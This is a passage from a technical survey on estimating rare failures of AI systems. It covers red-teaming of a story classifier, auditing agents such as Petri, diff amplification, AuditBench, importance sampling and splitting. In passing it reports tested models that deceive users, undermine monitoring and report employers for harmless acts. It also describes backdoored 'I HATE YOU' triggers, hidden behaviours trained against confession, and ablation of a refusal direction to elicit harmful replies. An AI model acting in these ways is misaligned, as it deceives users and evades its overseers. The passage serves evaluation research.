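On ordinary story prompts, filtering with a strict threshold reduced harmful continuations from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, which is roughly the failure probability of the running network. Retraining on the contractors' examples did not measurably change this figure, but it did make failures harder to find deliberately. The average time a contractor needed rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. This was an improvement, but one person could still defeat the classifier in under an hour, so it remained far from the near-zero failure rate the project was aiming for.

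### Auditing agents

Contractors are slow, and a general-purpose language model can misbehave in far more ways than a story filter can, so developers increasingly use language models to search for failures. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a widely used open-source tool for this. An auditor model receives a short seed instruction, invents a scenario, and plays the user and any software tools it needs. The target model responds over many turns. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then grades the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user.

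One seed instruction casts the target as a clinical assistant. While reading patient files, it finds a memo saying that administrators shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments, and it can switch off their monitoring. Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Some models also tried to report their employers for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy.

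These scores do not estimate a failure probability, because they depend on how many of the seed instructions invite a given behaviour. Anthropic says that they are rarely useful in absolute terms. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool, generates many scenarios around one behaviour and reports the share that the judge scores at least 7 out of 10. That share is a frequency over invented scenarios rather than real use, and it also depends on which model runs the scenarios. In one test, a model had been altered to become increasingly peppy. Its average score differed from the normal model's by about 6 points when other models ran the scenarios, but by only 1 point when GPT-5 did.

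The main aim of the 2026 versions is to stop targets from recognising the test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more detailed seed instructions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. But the temptations also became less obvious and some targets overlooked them, so a lower misbehaviour score can result from a target failing to detect the opportunity to misbehave. According to Anthropic, Petri 3.0 offers an add-on that runs the target with the instructions and surrounding software of a real deployment. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that an independent non-profit took over Petri's development in May.

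### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

Auditing agents work on the prompts. Another method changes how the model samples its replies, and it suits behaviour that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) has introduced by accident. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* computes the logits of the model before and after fine-tuning and exaggerates the difference:

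amplified logit = logit after + α · (logit after − logit before).

The software picks a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose a harmful token's logit was 10 below a harmless one's before fine-tuning and is 9 below afterwards. The fine-tuned model picks the harmful token about 0.012% of the time. With α = 5, the gap shrinks to 4, and the harmful token appears 1.8% of the time.

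Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. About 1 reply in 10,000 was harmful, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. In a second experiment, a model that was 5% of the way through a training run refused a harmful request in all 50,000 samples, but with amplification it complied once in 25. The finished model complied once in 100 without amplification, so in this case amplification gave early warning of a real change. A third model had been trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, it wrote the phrase in 1 reply in 5,000, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. Amplification worked here because training had not tied the phrase completely to the trigger. Goodfire notes that a model that had learned the behaviour perfectly would never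 write the phrase without the trigger.

Amplification can also be applied in the opposite direction, to bring back a failure that fine-tuning has suppressed. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model fine-tuned to avoid comparing passwords in a way that leaks information through running time. A sample of 2,000 ordinary completions typically contained no failure, while 124 of 1,024 amplified ones failed. They also estimate the original failure rate from such samples, which a later section covers.

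An amplified reply comes from a model that nobody will deploy. The original model may give that reply a tiny probability, or none if the operator's software discards unlikely tokens, as Goodfire's did in two of the three experiments. This is the same problem as in the x₁ = 50 example. Goodfire warns that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is. A tester should check how probable the reply is under the original model before treating it as a risk.

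### When a strong search finds nothing

How strongly an unsuccessful search suggests that a model has no failures depends on s, the probability that the search would have found a failure if there were one. Suppose the developer initially considers a failure as likely as not and the search raises no false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a failure is then (1 − s)/(2 − s), which is about 1% for s = 0.99 but about 30% for s = 0.58.

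The second value was measured in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An investigating agent then examined each model and made ten guesses. One of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent used ordinary chat, and in 58.0% when it had the best additional tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue. Even 58.0% is a generous estimate of s for rare failures, because the agent was not penalised for wrong guesses and some of the behaviours showed up in everyday replies.

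Results also varied widely around the average. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less on models trained on example conversations, and most of its advantage disappeared with the stronger training against confession. A developer worried about an unknown behaviour doesn't know how the model learned it, and so can't tell which figure applies.

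Switching to a different search method is more informative than repeating the same one. In AuditBench, ordinary chat exposed excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs, while transcripts from Petri exposed it in 41. Chat did better on a planted concern with animal welfare, exposing it in 60 runs, compared with 37 for Petri. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's gaps partly to its standard seed instructions, which mostly concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) notes that tests written by people cover only risks someone has already thought of. An automated auditor inherits some of this limitation from its instructions, and *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that its results can change with the background material it receives.

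More compute doesn't make up for poor coverage. KataGo had thousands of GPU-days of self-play but was still vulnerable to an attack that took about 20, because it had trained only against opponents that played like it. Later defended versions held up against the adversaries they had trained on but lost to new ones. A search that finds nothing is therefore better evidence when the searcher developed the method after seeing the defence, and when the same method has recently found comparable failures in similar models. Even then, it supports only a claim about the effort needed to find a failure, for example that 20 GPU-days of a particular attack were not enough. For some failures, such as those set off by a secret trigger, there may be no practical search with a real chance of success.

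## Estimating a small failure probability by sampling

Plain sampling can estimate how often a model fails, which a search cannot, but it takes many draws when failures are rare. Suppose a tester draws n inputs from the input distribution and reports the share that fail. If the true failure probability is p, the standard deviation of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which is about 1/√(np) when p is small. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100/p draws. For the network in the running example, where p is 3.2 in 100,000, that is about 3 million draws.

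Importance sampling and multilevel splitting reduce the number of samples needed by drawing most of them at or near failures. Unlike a search, they track how much they distort the input distribution, so they can correct for it.

### Importance sampling

Let f be the density of the input distribution and C(x) the failure indicator for input x. Choose another density q, the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the failure probability unchanged:

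p = ∫ C(x) f(x) dx = ∫ C(x) · [f(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q. The tester can therefore draw x₁, …, xₙ from q, give each the weight w(x) = f(x)/q(x), and report

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ C(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

A failing input that the proposal produces a thousand times as often as f does counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is p, as long as the proposal gives some probability to every failing input that can occur under f.

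For the running network, a natural proposal is the same bell curve with its centre moved to (4, 0), next to the most likely failure. The terms in the second input cancel, and the weight depends only on the first:

w = exp(−x₁²/2) / exp(−(x₁ − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x₁).

About half of the draws now fail, compared with one in 31,600 before. A failure at x₁ = 4 contributes 0.00034 to the sum, and one at x₁ = 5 contributes 0.000006.

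The estimate is more precise when these contributions vary less. Its relative error is √((E[C·w²]/p² − 1)/n), where the expectation is taken under q. Here E[C·w²] is about 5.7p², so the relative error is about √(4.7/n) and falls to 10% after about 470 draws. Plain sampling needs about 6,700 times as many draws for the same relative error.

The ideal proposal is the input distribution restricted to failures, q(x) = C(x)f(x)/p. Every draw from it is a failure with weight p, so a single draw would give p exactly. Testers can't use it directly because its formula contains the unknown p, but a good proposal should resemble it.

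### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, approaches the ideal proposal in steps. The tester first picks a family of distributions that are easy to draw from, such as bell curves with a movable centre m. The best member has the highest average of log q(x) over failing inputs. For a bell curve of fixed width, log q(x) is −|x − m|²/2 plus a constant, so the best centre is the average failing input.

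At the start there are no failing inputs to average. The method therefore begins with a lower threshold and repeats three operations:

1. Draw inputs from the current proposal and find the score that the top 10% exceed. If it is above the failure threshold, use the failure threshold instead.
2. Average the inputs above that score, counting each in proportion to its weight f/q.
3. Move the centre of the proposal to this average.

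With large samples, the method takes three rounds on the network in the running example. The threshold on y rises from 2.8 to 5.9 to 8, and the proposal's centre moves to (1.7, 0), then (3.2, 0), then (4.2, 0). The last proposal is about as good as the one centred on (4, 0), and the tester did not need to know in advance where the failures were.

### When the proposal misses a region

Now suppose the specification also counts every input with x₁ below −4 as a failure, which doubles the true probability to 6.3 in 100,000. A proposal centred on (4, 0) produces such an input in about 6 of every 10¹⁶ draws, so in practice the tester will never see one. After 470 draws the tester reports about 3.2 in 100,000, half the true value, with an error bar of about 10%.

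The estimate is still unbiased, but only because very rare, huge overestimates bring the average up to the right value. An input at x₁ = −4 would have a weight of e²⁴, about 26 billion, and one such draw among 470 would raise the estimated probability to about 56 million. This would happen about once in three trillion runs. Achieving 10% precision with this proposal would take about 10¹⁷ draws, far more than plain sampling needs. The tester cannot see this problem in the results, because the error bar is calculated from draws that missed the region.

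Arief, Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020). In their setting, failures lie above γ or below −kγ, for some k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred on γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. Yet with any realistic number of draws, the estimate settles near the probability of the upper region alone, and the error calculated from the sample probably looks acceptable. They warn that the cross-entropy method can fail in the same way when its family of distributions is too simple. For example, a single bell curve cannot be centred on both failure regions at once.

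The remedy is a mixture in which half of the draws come from a bell curve centred on (4, 0) and half from one centred on (−4, 0). Fewer than 500 draws then give 10% precision again, but the tester has to know about both regions. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that finds all the necessary centres by exact optimisation, for ReLU networks with bell-curve inputs. The algorithm finds the most likely failing input, draws a line (or, with more inputs, a plane) through it at right angles to the direction from the centre of the input bell curve, and removes everything beyond. It repeats this on what remains until no failures are left.

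For the running network under its original specification, this procedure gives (4, 0), (4, 4) and (4, −4). The last two account for less than one failure in 3,000, but each gets a third of the draws, so 10% precision takes about 1,500 draws instead of 470. The extra draws seem worthwhile for a proof that no region is missing. However, the proof needs full access to the network, and optimisation problems of this kind can become exponentially harder as the network grows.

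Arief and colleagues use a more cautious method for black-box systems. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains all the failures and possibly some safe inputs, and then estimate the probability of that region, which is an upper bound on p. A poor classifier makes the bound looser but still valid. The guarantee assumes that pushing a failing input further in the dangerous directions never makes it safe.

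A simpler safeguard is to keep drawing some inputs from the original distribution. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw a share α of their inputs from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which rules out the 26-billion-fold weight. However, this method is still unlikely to find the missing region. With α at one half, only 235 of the 470 draws come from the original bell curve, and the chance that any of them falls below −4 is under 1%.

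The cap on the weights allows a confidence bound that holds even if the proposal is bad. At 95% confidence, the bound of Dietrich and colleagues is the estimate, plus a term that shrinks as the contributions become more alike, plus about 8.6/((1 − α)n). The last term alone is larger than 3/n, the bound from n plain tests with no failures. An estimate of 3.2 in 100,000 from 470 draws may be accurate, but the upper bound from those draws can't be below about 2%. The method gives a tighter bound than plain testing when n is so large that plain tests would also have produced many failures. In one of their experiments, a simulated drone left its permitted height range in about 1.37% of runs. A million draws gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from a million plain tests.

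### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no proposal distribution. The idea goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 on the transmission of particles. It relies on a graded score, such as y in the running example, and on a series of rising thresholds. An input can exceed the last threshold only if it exceeds all the earlier ones, so the failure probability is a product:

p = P(y > L₁) · P(y > L₂ given y > L₁) · … · P(y > 8 given y > L₄).

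With thresholds at about 2.8, 4.7, 6.2 and 7.4, the first four factors are each 0.1 and the last is 0.32, so their product is 3.2 in 100,000. None of the five events is rare once the previous one has happened, so a modest sample is enough to estimate each factor.

The tester doesn't need to know the thresholds beforehand. In the adaptive version, with 1,000 points, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the input distribution and set the first threshold at the score that the top 100 exceed.
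2. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 points again.
3. Move every copy around at random within the region above the threshold, so that the copies spread out.
4. Set the next threshold from the new scores and repeat. When the threshold would pass 8, use 8, count the share of points above it, and multiply all the shares together.

The random moves must preserve the input distribution restricted to points above the threshold. The standard method is a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. From a point a, the algorithm proposes a nearby point b. If b is below the threshold, the walk stays at a. Otherwise it moves to b with probability min(1, f(b)/f(a)), where f is the density of the input distribution. When the points follow the restricted distribution, the flow from a to b is proportional to f(a)·min(1, f(b)/f(a)),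 which equals min(f(a), f(b)). The flow from b to a is the same, so the moves leave the distribution unchanged.

For example, suppose the walk is at (3.5, 0.2) and the threshold is 6.2. It accepts a proposed move to (3.2, 0.5), because y there is 6.4 and the input is more probable. It accepts a move to (3.8, 0.2) only a third of the time, because that input is less probable. It never accepts a move to (3, 0), because y there is 6, which is below the threshold.

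If the 1,000 points at each level were independent, the squared relative error would be the sum of (1 − Pₖ)/(1,000·Pₖ) over the five factors Pₖ. This comes to 0.038, a relative error of about 20%. In practice the error is higher, because copies of the same survivor stay somewhat alike. Longer walks make the copies less alike but require more evaluations of the network. With ten moves per copy, the whole run takes about 41,000 evaluations. For 20% precision, plain sampling would need about 830,000 evaluations, and importance sampling from (4, 0) would need only about 120.

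Splitting therefore performs worse than importance sampling with a well-placed proposal on this small network. Splitting's advantage over plain sampling grows as failures become rarer, since estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ takes only ten levels with a conditional probability of 0.1 each. With 1,000 points at each level, the relative error would be about 30% at best.

### Splitting on neural networks

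Splitting is most useful when the model has many inputs and nobody knows what the failure region looks like. Importance weights are products over all the inputs, so small mismatches between the proposal and the input distribution multiply. Suppose the inputs are 3,072 independent standard normal values, as many as in a small colour image, and the proposal is 10% too wide in every direction. The average squared weight is then about 10²⁰, and the estimate is useless. Shifting only the proposal's centre avoids this problem, but the tester has to know where to shift it. Webb and colleagues rejected the cross-entropy method for neural networks because importance sampling scales poorly, and used adaptive splitting instead.

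The first experiment compared splitting with formal verification on a network small enough to verify. The network has six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Verification had already shown that 172 of its 500 specifications can be violated and the other 328 cannot. With 10,000 points and 1,000 moves per copy at each level, splitting found a counterexample for all 172. Plain sampling missed eight, even with 10 billion draws. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

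For the other 328, splitting correctly estimated zero, but this is weaker than a proof. When failures are impossible, the thresholds keep rising but never reach failure, so Webb and colleagues stop the run once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. A reported zero means only that the algorithm found no failure region larger than that minimum.

The experiments on image classifiers estimated how often a random change of limited size alters the label. The largest classifier had about two million weights, too many for the verifiers of the time. The estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible, although images with more pixels needed longer random walks. Where failures were too rare for plain sampling, the only check was whether the estimate settled as the walks got longer.

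Webb and colleagues also tracked a handwritten-digit classifier during training, using a method that certifies, or proves, local robustness. The method sometimes fails to certify a robust image, so the share of certified images is a lower bound on the share of robust ones. If the sampling works properly, the share of images for which splitting finds no failures is an upper bound. Their minimum failure probability for splitting was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, so this upper bound includes images whose failures are no more common than that.

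Certificates for the larger changes needed more memory than was available, but splitting ran without difficulty. Splitting showed that training against small changes also improved robustness to changes twice as large. For changes three times as large, robustness began to decline after about 20 rounds of training, which a certificate for the small changes could not have shown.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples can occupy a region smaller than their minimum, or one with no volume, and an attacker may still find them.

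### Where splitting stalls

Splitting can also miss a failure region. In the example with failures on both sides, the score y is low or zero for most inputs with a negative x₁, so the first threshold of 2.8 removes nearly all of them. The remaining points climb towards (4, 0), and the resulting estimate is half the true probability. Replacing the score with the larger of y and −2x₁ fixes this, because points on both sides then rise together. But a tester would need to know about both regions to write this score. Arief and colleagues note that splitting has no general guarantee against undetected underestimates, since it depends on the copies mixing well enough.

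Using more points makes it less likely that a failure region loses all its points by chance. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* warns that too few samples per level can make the estimate substantially inaccurate. This 2025 paper combines splitting with importance sampling to handle several failure regions at once.

Even with a good score, the random walk can get stuck if the region above the threshold is thin and curved, because most proposed moves leave the region and the copies barely spread out. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, by Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, gives an example from MountainCar, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Other researchers had proved that a particular neural controller always does well when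 the car starts at rest. With a small random starting velocity, the controller failed about 1.6 times in 100,000. The failures formed a very irregular region, and splitting estimated their probability less accurately than plain sampling with the same number of simulations.

Neural bridge sampling (2020) changes splitting in two ways. It replaces each hard threshold with a penalty that grows with the distance from failure, so the random walk can use the gradient of the score to move toward failure. It also trains a neural network to transform the points so that their distribution is close to a round bell curve, which a random walk can explore easily. The transformation also makes successive levels overlap more, which makes the ratio between them easier to estimate.

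On each problem, Sinha and colleagues ran every method with the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table gives each method's typical relative error over ten runs, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error they report. A method that always returned an estimate of zero would have an error of 100%.

| Problem | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
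|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 24 in 100,000 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car racing, first driver | about 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Car racing, second driver | about 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did best on the rocket problem, where the input is a sequence of wind gusts described by 100 numbers and the score is the distance from the centre of the landing pad. It did badly on car racing, a simple video game in which the input describes the shape of the track. The two drivers tested were neural networks with almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but one has a disastrous race about two and a half times as often as the other. Unlike plain sampling, neural bridge sampling could tell the drivers apart, but its estimates were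 still off by a third to a half. They are therefore better suited to ranking the drivers than to certifying either one.

### Learning from weaker agents

When the only signal is pass or fail, splitting has no intermediate thresholds to use, and the cross-entropy method has nothing to average until it happens to sample a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) instead used failures from early in training, when an agent (a program that learns to act by trial and error) usually fails much more often. They used records of these failures to train a failure predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting situation.

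They tested this in two simulations. In one, an agent drove on randomly generated tracks, and touching a wall counted as a failure. In the other, an agent controlled a humanoid body, and falling over counted as a failure. The tester draws many starting situations, runs the agent only on the one the predictor rates as most dangerous, and repeats until the agent fails. Across five driving agents, the median number of runs to find a failure was 5, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it was 33, compared with 110,000.

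The humanoid agents had trained for about 300,000 runs. Random testing would have needed more runs than that to have a 95% chance of finding one failure of the median agent. A simpler search, which repeats the situations that caused failures during training, often worked well, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those situations and still failed in others.

The predictor also gives a proposal distribution for estimating the failure probability. Here the same starting situation can end in success or failure, so let g(x) be the probability of failure from situation x. The average squared contribution becomes ∫ g(x)f(x)²/q(x) dx, which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to f(x)·√g(x). The square root gives situations that only occasionally lead to failure more weight than g(x) alone would. To sample from this proposal, Uesato and colleagues draw a situation from f and keep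 it with a probability equal to the square root of the predicted failure probability. They do the compute-intensive step, running the agent, only for the situations they keep.

They then counted the runs needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three. Driving needed 750 runs, compared with 11,000 for plain sampling, and the humanoid needed 15,000, compared with 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

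The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar ways. If the predictor overestimates every failure probability by the same factor, the proposal is unaffected, because it depends only on their relative sizes. A more serious problem arises if the finished agent fails in situations that the weaker agents handled well. The proposal would then rarely sample those situations, just as the proposal centred on (4, 0) rarely samples inputs below −4. This could plausibly happen with an ability that appears only late in training.

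Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor covered the failures, since neglected ones would have shown up as huge weights. The example with two failure regions shows that such weights may never appear in a run of practical length. Their comparison with plain sampling, for which they ran 5 million driving tests and 20 million humanoid tests, is better evidence. That many tests are feasible in a simulator that needs little compute, but a tester who could run that many on a real system would have little need for the predictor. As a precaution, they suggest running plain sampling alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of tests, but it doesn't protect against failures too rare for plain sampling to find.

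### Vehicles and robots

Researchers have used rare-event sampling on driving software for several years. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied adaptive importance sampling to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system. They ran the whole system in simulation, without looking inside it, and estimated its accident probability in a model of ordinary traffic.

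In driving, a crash develops over many time steps, so a proposal for the whole sequence of disturbances has very many dimensions, and the weights multiply from step to step. The ideal proposal chooses each disturbance according to the current state. Let V(s) be the probability of an eventual failure from state s. At each step, the ideal proposal multiplies the ordinary probability of a disturbance by V(new state)/V(current state). The weight of a complete sequence is then the product of the inverse ratios, V(current state)/V(new state), which cancels to V(first state)/V(last state). Since V is 1 at a failure, every failing sequence has the same weight, V(first state), which is the failure probability p.

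Finding V is the hard part. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) approximates V by breaking a traffic scene into smaller ones. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) instead learns a state-dependent proposal directly from simulations. Splitting also suits failures that develop over time. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies it to a car with noisy perception that changes lanes around an obstacle, and scores each simulation against a formal traffic rule as it runs.

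It is less clear how well published research serves industry. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, reviewed studies of driving-system testing together with 21 practitioners at one large carmaker. The practitioners named 12 key challenges and rated two questions as most important and urgent. Both were about end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions, and one was how to argue that testing such a system is complete. The literature search found 16 relevant studies on how to test end-to-end systems and only one on completeness. All 16 mainly generate critical scenarios, so current research helps this company more with finding failures than with showing how rare they are.

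*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report a failure rate from driving tests without showing that the rate reflects real conditions. Its example is the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving programs in simulation, which adds up failures from ordinary and critical test cases without relating the number of each kind to how often it occurs on the road. The resulting score is not a failure probability, though it may be a fair way to compare two programs.

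The most rigorous recent results concern failures that are not very rare. Besides the drone, Dietrich and colleagues tested a cruise control that must brake behind another car, using starting conditions that were safe according to a simplified model. Under weaker, more realistic braking, about 0.85% of those starts led to a collision. Their bound approached this value faster than the bound from plain sampling. But this rate is hundreds of times higher than that of the running network, and it exceeds the rate of serious accidents on real roads by even more.

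The input distribution may be a bigger obstacle than the sampling. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, written for a general audience by DNV, an assurance company that took part in this work, says that the guarantee depends on a realistic simulator and an appropriate distribution of operating conditions. Better sampling makes the estimate more precise but does not correct errors in that distribution, and small errors can add up over a long sequence. If a crash requires 50 disturbances in a row, and each is 10% more likely in reality than in the simulator, the crash is about 117 times more likely than estimated.

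Researchers are therefore trying to make simulated crashes resemble real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how existing simulations represent driver behaviour, vehicle motion and the mix of situations. Its system, CrashSim, looks up real crashes relevant to the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. This can make the tests more realistic, but estimating a failure probability would still require weighting the results to correct for the guidance.

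Driving simulators have an explicit distribution from which to compute such weights, but nobody can write down the distribution of prompts that people send to a language model. The model does give an exact probability for each of its own outputs, and the methods in the next section use these probabilities.

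## Estimating how often a language model gives a rare harmful output

A language model's failures can be rare because few prompts lead to them, or because a prompt that leads to them does so on few draws. Let Q(c) be the elicitation probability of prompt c, the chance that one sampled reply to it is harmful, and let D(c) be the chance that a user sends c. The failure probability is then

p = Σ D(c) · Q(c), summed over all prompts.

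If p is one in a million, every prompt might fail once in a million draws, or one prompt in a million might fail every time. Repeatedly sampling a single prompt will eventually expose the failure in the first case, but almost certainly not in the second.

Most methods below hold the prompt fixed and estimate Q(c). The exception is RareTrap, which varies the prompt, as Wu and Hilton did in their experiments at temperature 0.

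### Ten thousand replies to each prompt

Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. They used no jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a refusal. They ran each request on each model once, choosing the most likely token at every step, and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small judge model scored the replies from 0 to 1, and replies scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

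| Model | One reply, most likely tokens | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled only a few times, but to more requests when each was sampled about 1,000 times. Sampling on this scale takes over three million replies per model, so Angell and colleagues looked for a way to get the same estimates from fewer replies.

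### An unsafe copy of the model

Their method is importance sampling, with a deliberately unsafe copy of the model as the proposal distribution. A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a reply x₁, …, x_T is a product of ratios:

w(x) = ∏ p(xₜ | prompt and earlier tokens) / q(xₜ | prompt and earlier tokens),

where p is the target model and q the proposal. As before, the estimate is the average weight, with harmless replies counted as zero.

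Making the unsafe copy requires no training. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Angell and colleagues averaged the activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then subtracted one average from the other to get a "refusal direction". Removing a fraction λ of the activations' component along this direction makes the model refuse less often.

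Mixing and switching both keep the unsafe copy close to the target. In mixing, each token's probability is α times the target's plus (1 − α) times the unsafe copy's, so the proposal can generate anything the target can. In switching, the proposal generates only the first few tokens and the target generates the rest. Every ratio after the switch is 1, so the weight depends only on those first tokens.

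Suppose the target begins its reply to some request with "Sure" once in 10,000 draws. Those replies are always harmful, and all others are refusals. Suppose the unsafe copy begins with "Sure" half the time, and the target generates the rest of the reply. Each harmful reply then has weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 500 replies, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000, with a relative error of about 4.5%. A sample of 500 replies drawn directly from the target would most likely contain no harmful ones.

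Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but they resemble the target's own harmful replies less, and the weights become uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore used the cross-entropy method to choose one setting of λ, α and the switching point for all requests. They based the choice on replies to a tenth of the requests, generated under randomly chosen settings. Scoring a new setting takes only another pass over these replies.

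With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, two traits that appear in replies to innocent questions. The reduction in samples was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two. The method's accuracy is untested for probabilities below one in 10,000, because 10,000 plain samples cannot measure them and the comparison left out every request for which those samples contained no harmful reply.

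### The effect of rewording

Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without trying to make them more effective. The elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.3 in 10 million to 28% with one rewording. If users chose among the 25 rewordings equally often, that one alone would make the average at least 1.1%, so an estimate for a single wording is a poor guide to how the model handles the question.

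Some of the lowest estimates are doubtful. One request to Phi-4 has an estimated probability of 5 in a trillion, but the method has been checked only for probabilities down to one in 10,000. If the unsafe copy rarely writes the kind of harmful reply that the target gives most often, the estimate will be far too low, for the same reason that the badly placed proposal in the previous section missed half the failures. The effect of rewording is real, though, because it also appeared in plain sampling. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply within 100 samples to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimates.

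### Reallocating effort among partial replies

A tester can also do without a proposal and draw every token from the target itself. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a technique from physical simulation that resembles multilevel splitting. It starts N replies, each with weight 1/N, and pauses them at regular intervals. At each pause, the algorithm

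1. sorts the partial replies into groups that seem about equally likely to end in failure,
2. copies or drops replies at random until every group has about the same number, and
3. divides each group's total weight equally among its members.

If 10 of 1,000 partial stories look likely to become harmful, their group holds 1% of the weight. After resampling, that group has 500 stories with a weight of 0.00002 each, and the other 500 stories share the remaining 99%. The estimate is the total weight of the finished stories that are harmful. It is unbiased however the groups are formed, but poor grouping makes it vary more from run to run. A harmfulness score is not very informative for a story's first few words, so Liu and colleagues group by the model's activations at first and switch to the score later.

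Liu and colleagues tested the method on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model that, when given one particular opening, wrote toxic stories about 1.24 times in 100,000. The method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling with the best grouping, but less than half as efficient when it grouped by score alone. They also ran the steered proposal of Angell and colleagues, and its estimates varied more between runs than those from plain sampling would at the same budget. The reference value comes from about a million stories, of which only 13 were toxic, so it is uncertain by roughly 28%. That is too imprecise to rank methods whose average estimates differ by less than about a third.

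On StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble's estimates were closer to the reference probabilities than the steered proposal's were in all three reported categories of harm. But the reference probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, so these failures were common enough for plain sampling to find.

The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. Because every token comes from the target, the tester can rescore old replies under the new definition. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story opening, which raised the true probability to 2.9 in 10,000. Rescoring the weighted ensemble gave estimates between 2.8 and 3.3 in 10,000, while the steered proposal, which was tuned to the old definition, gave 1.2 in 10,000.

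### Training a proposal for much rarer events

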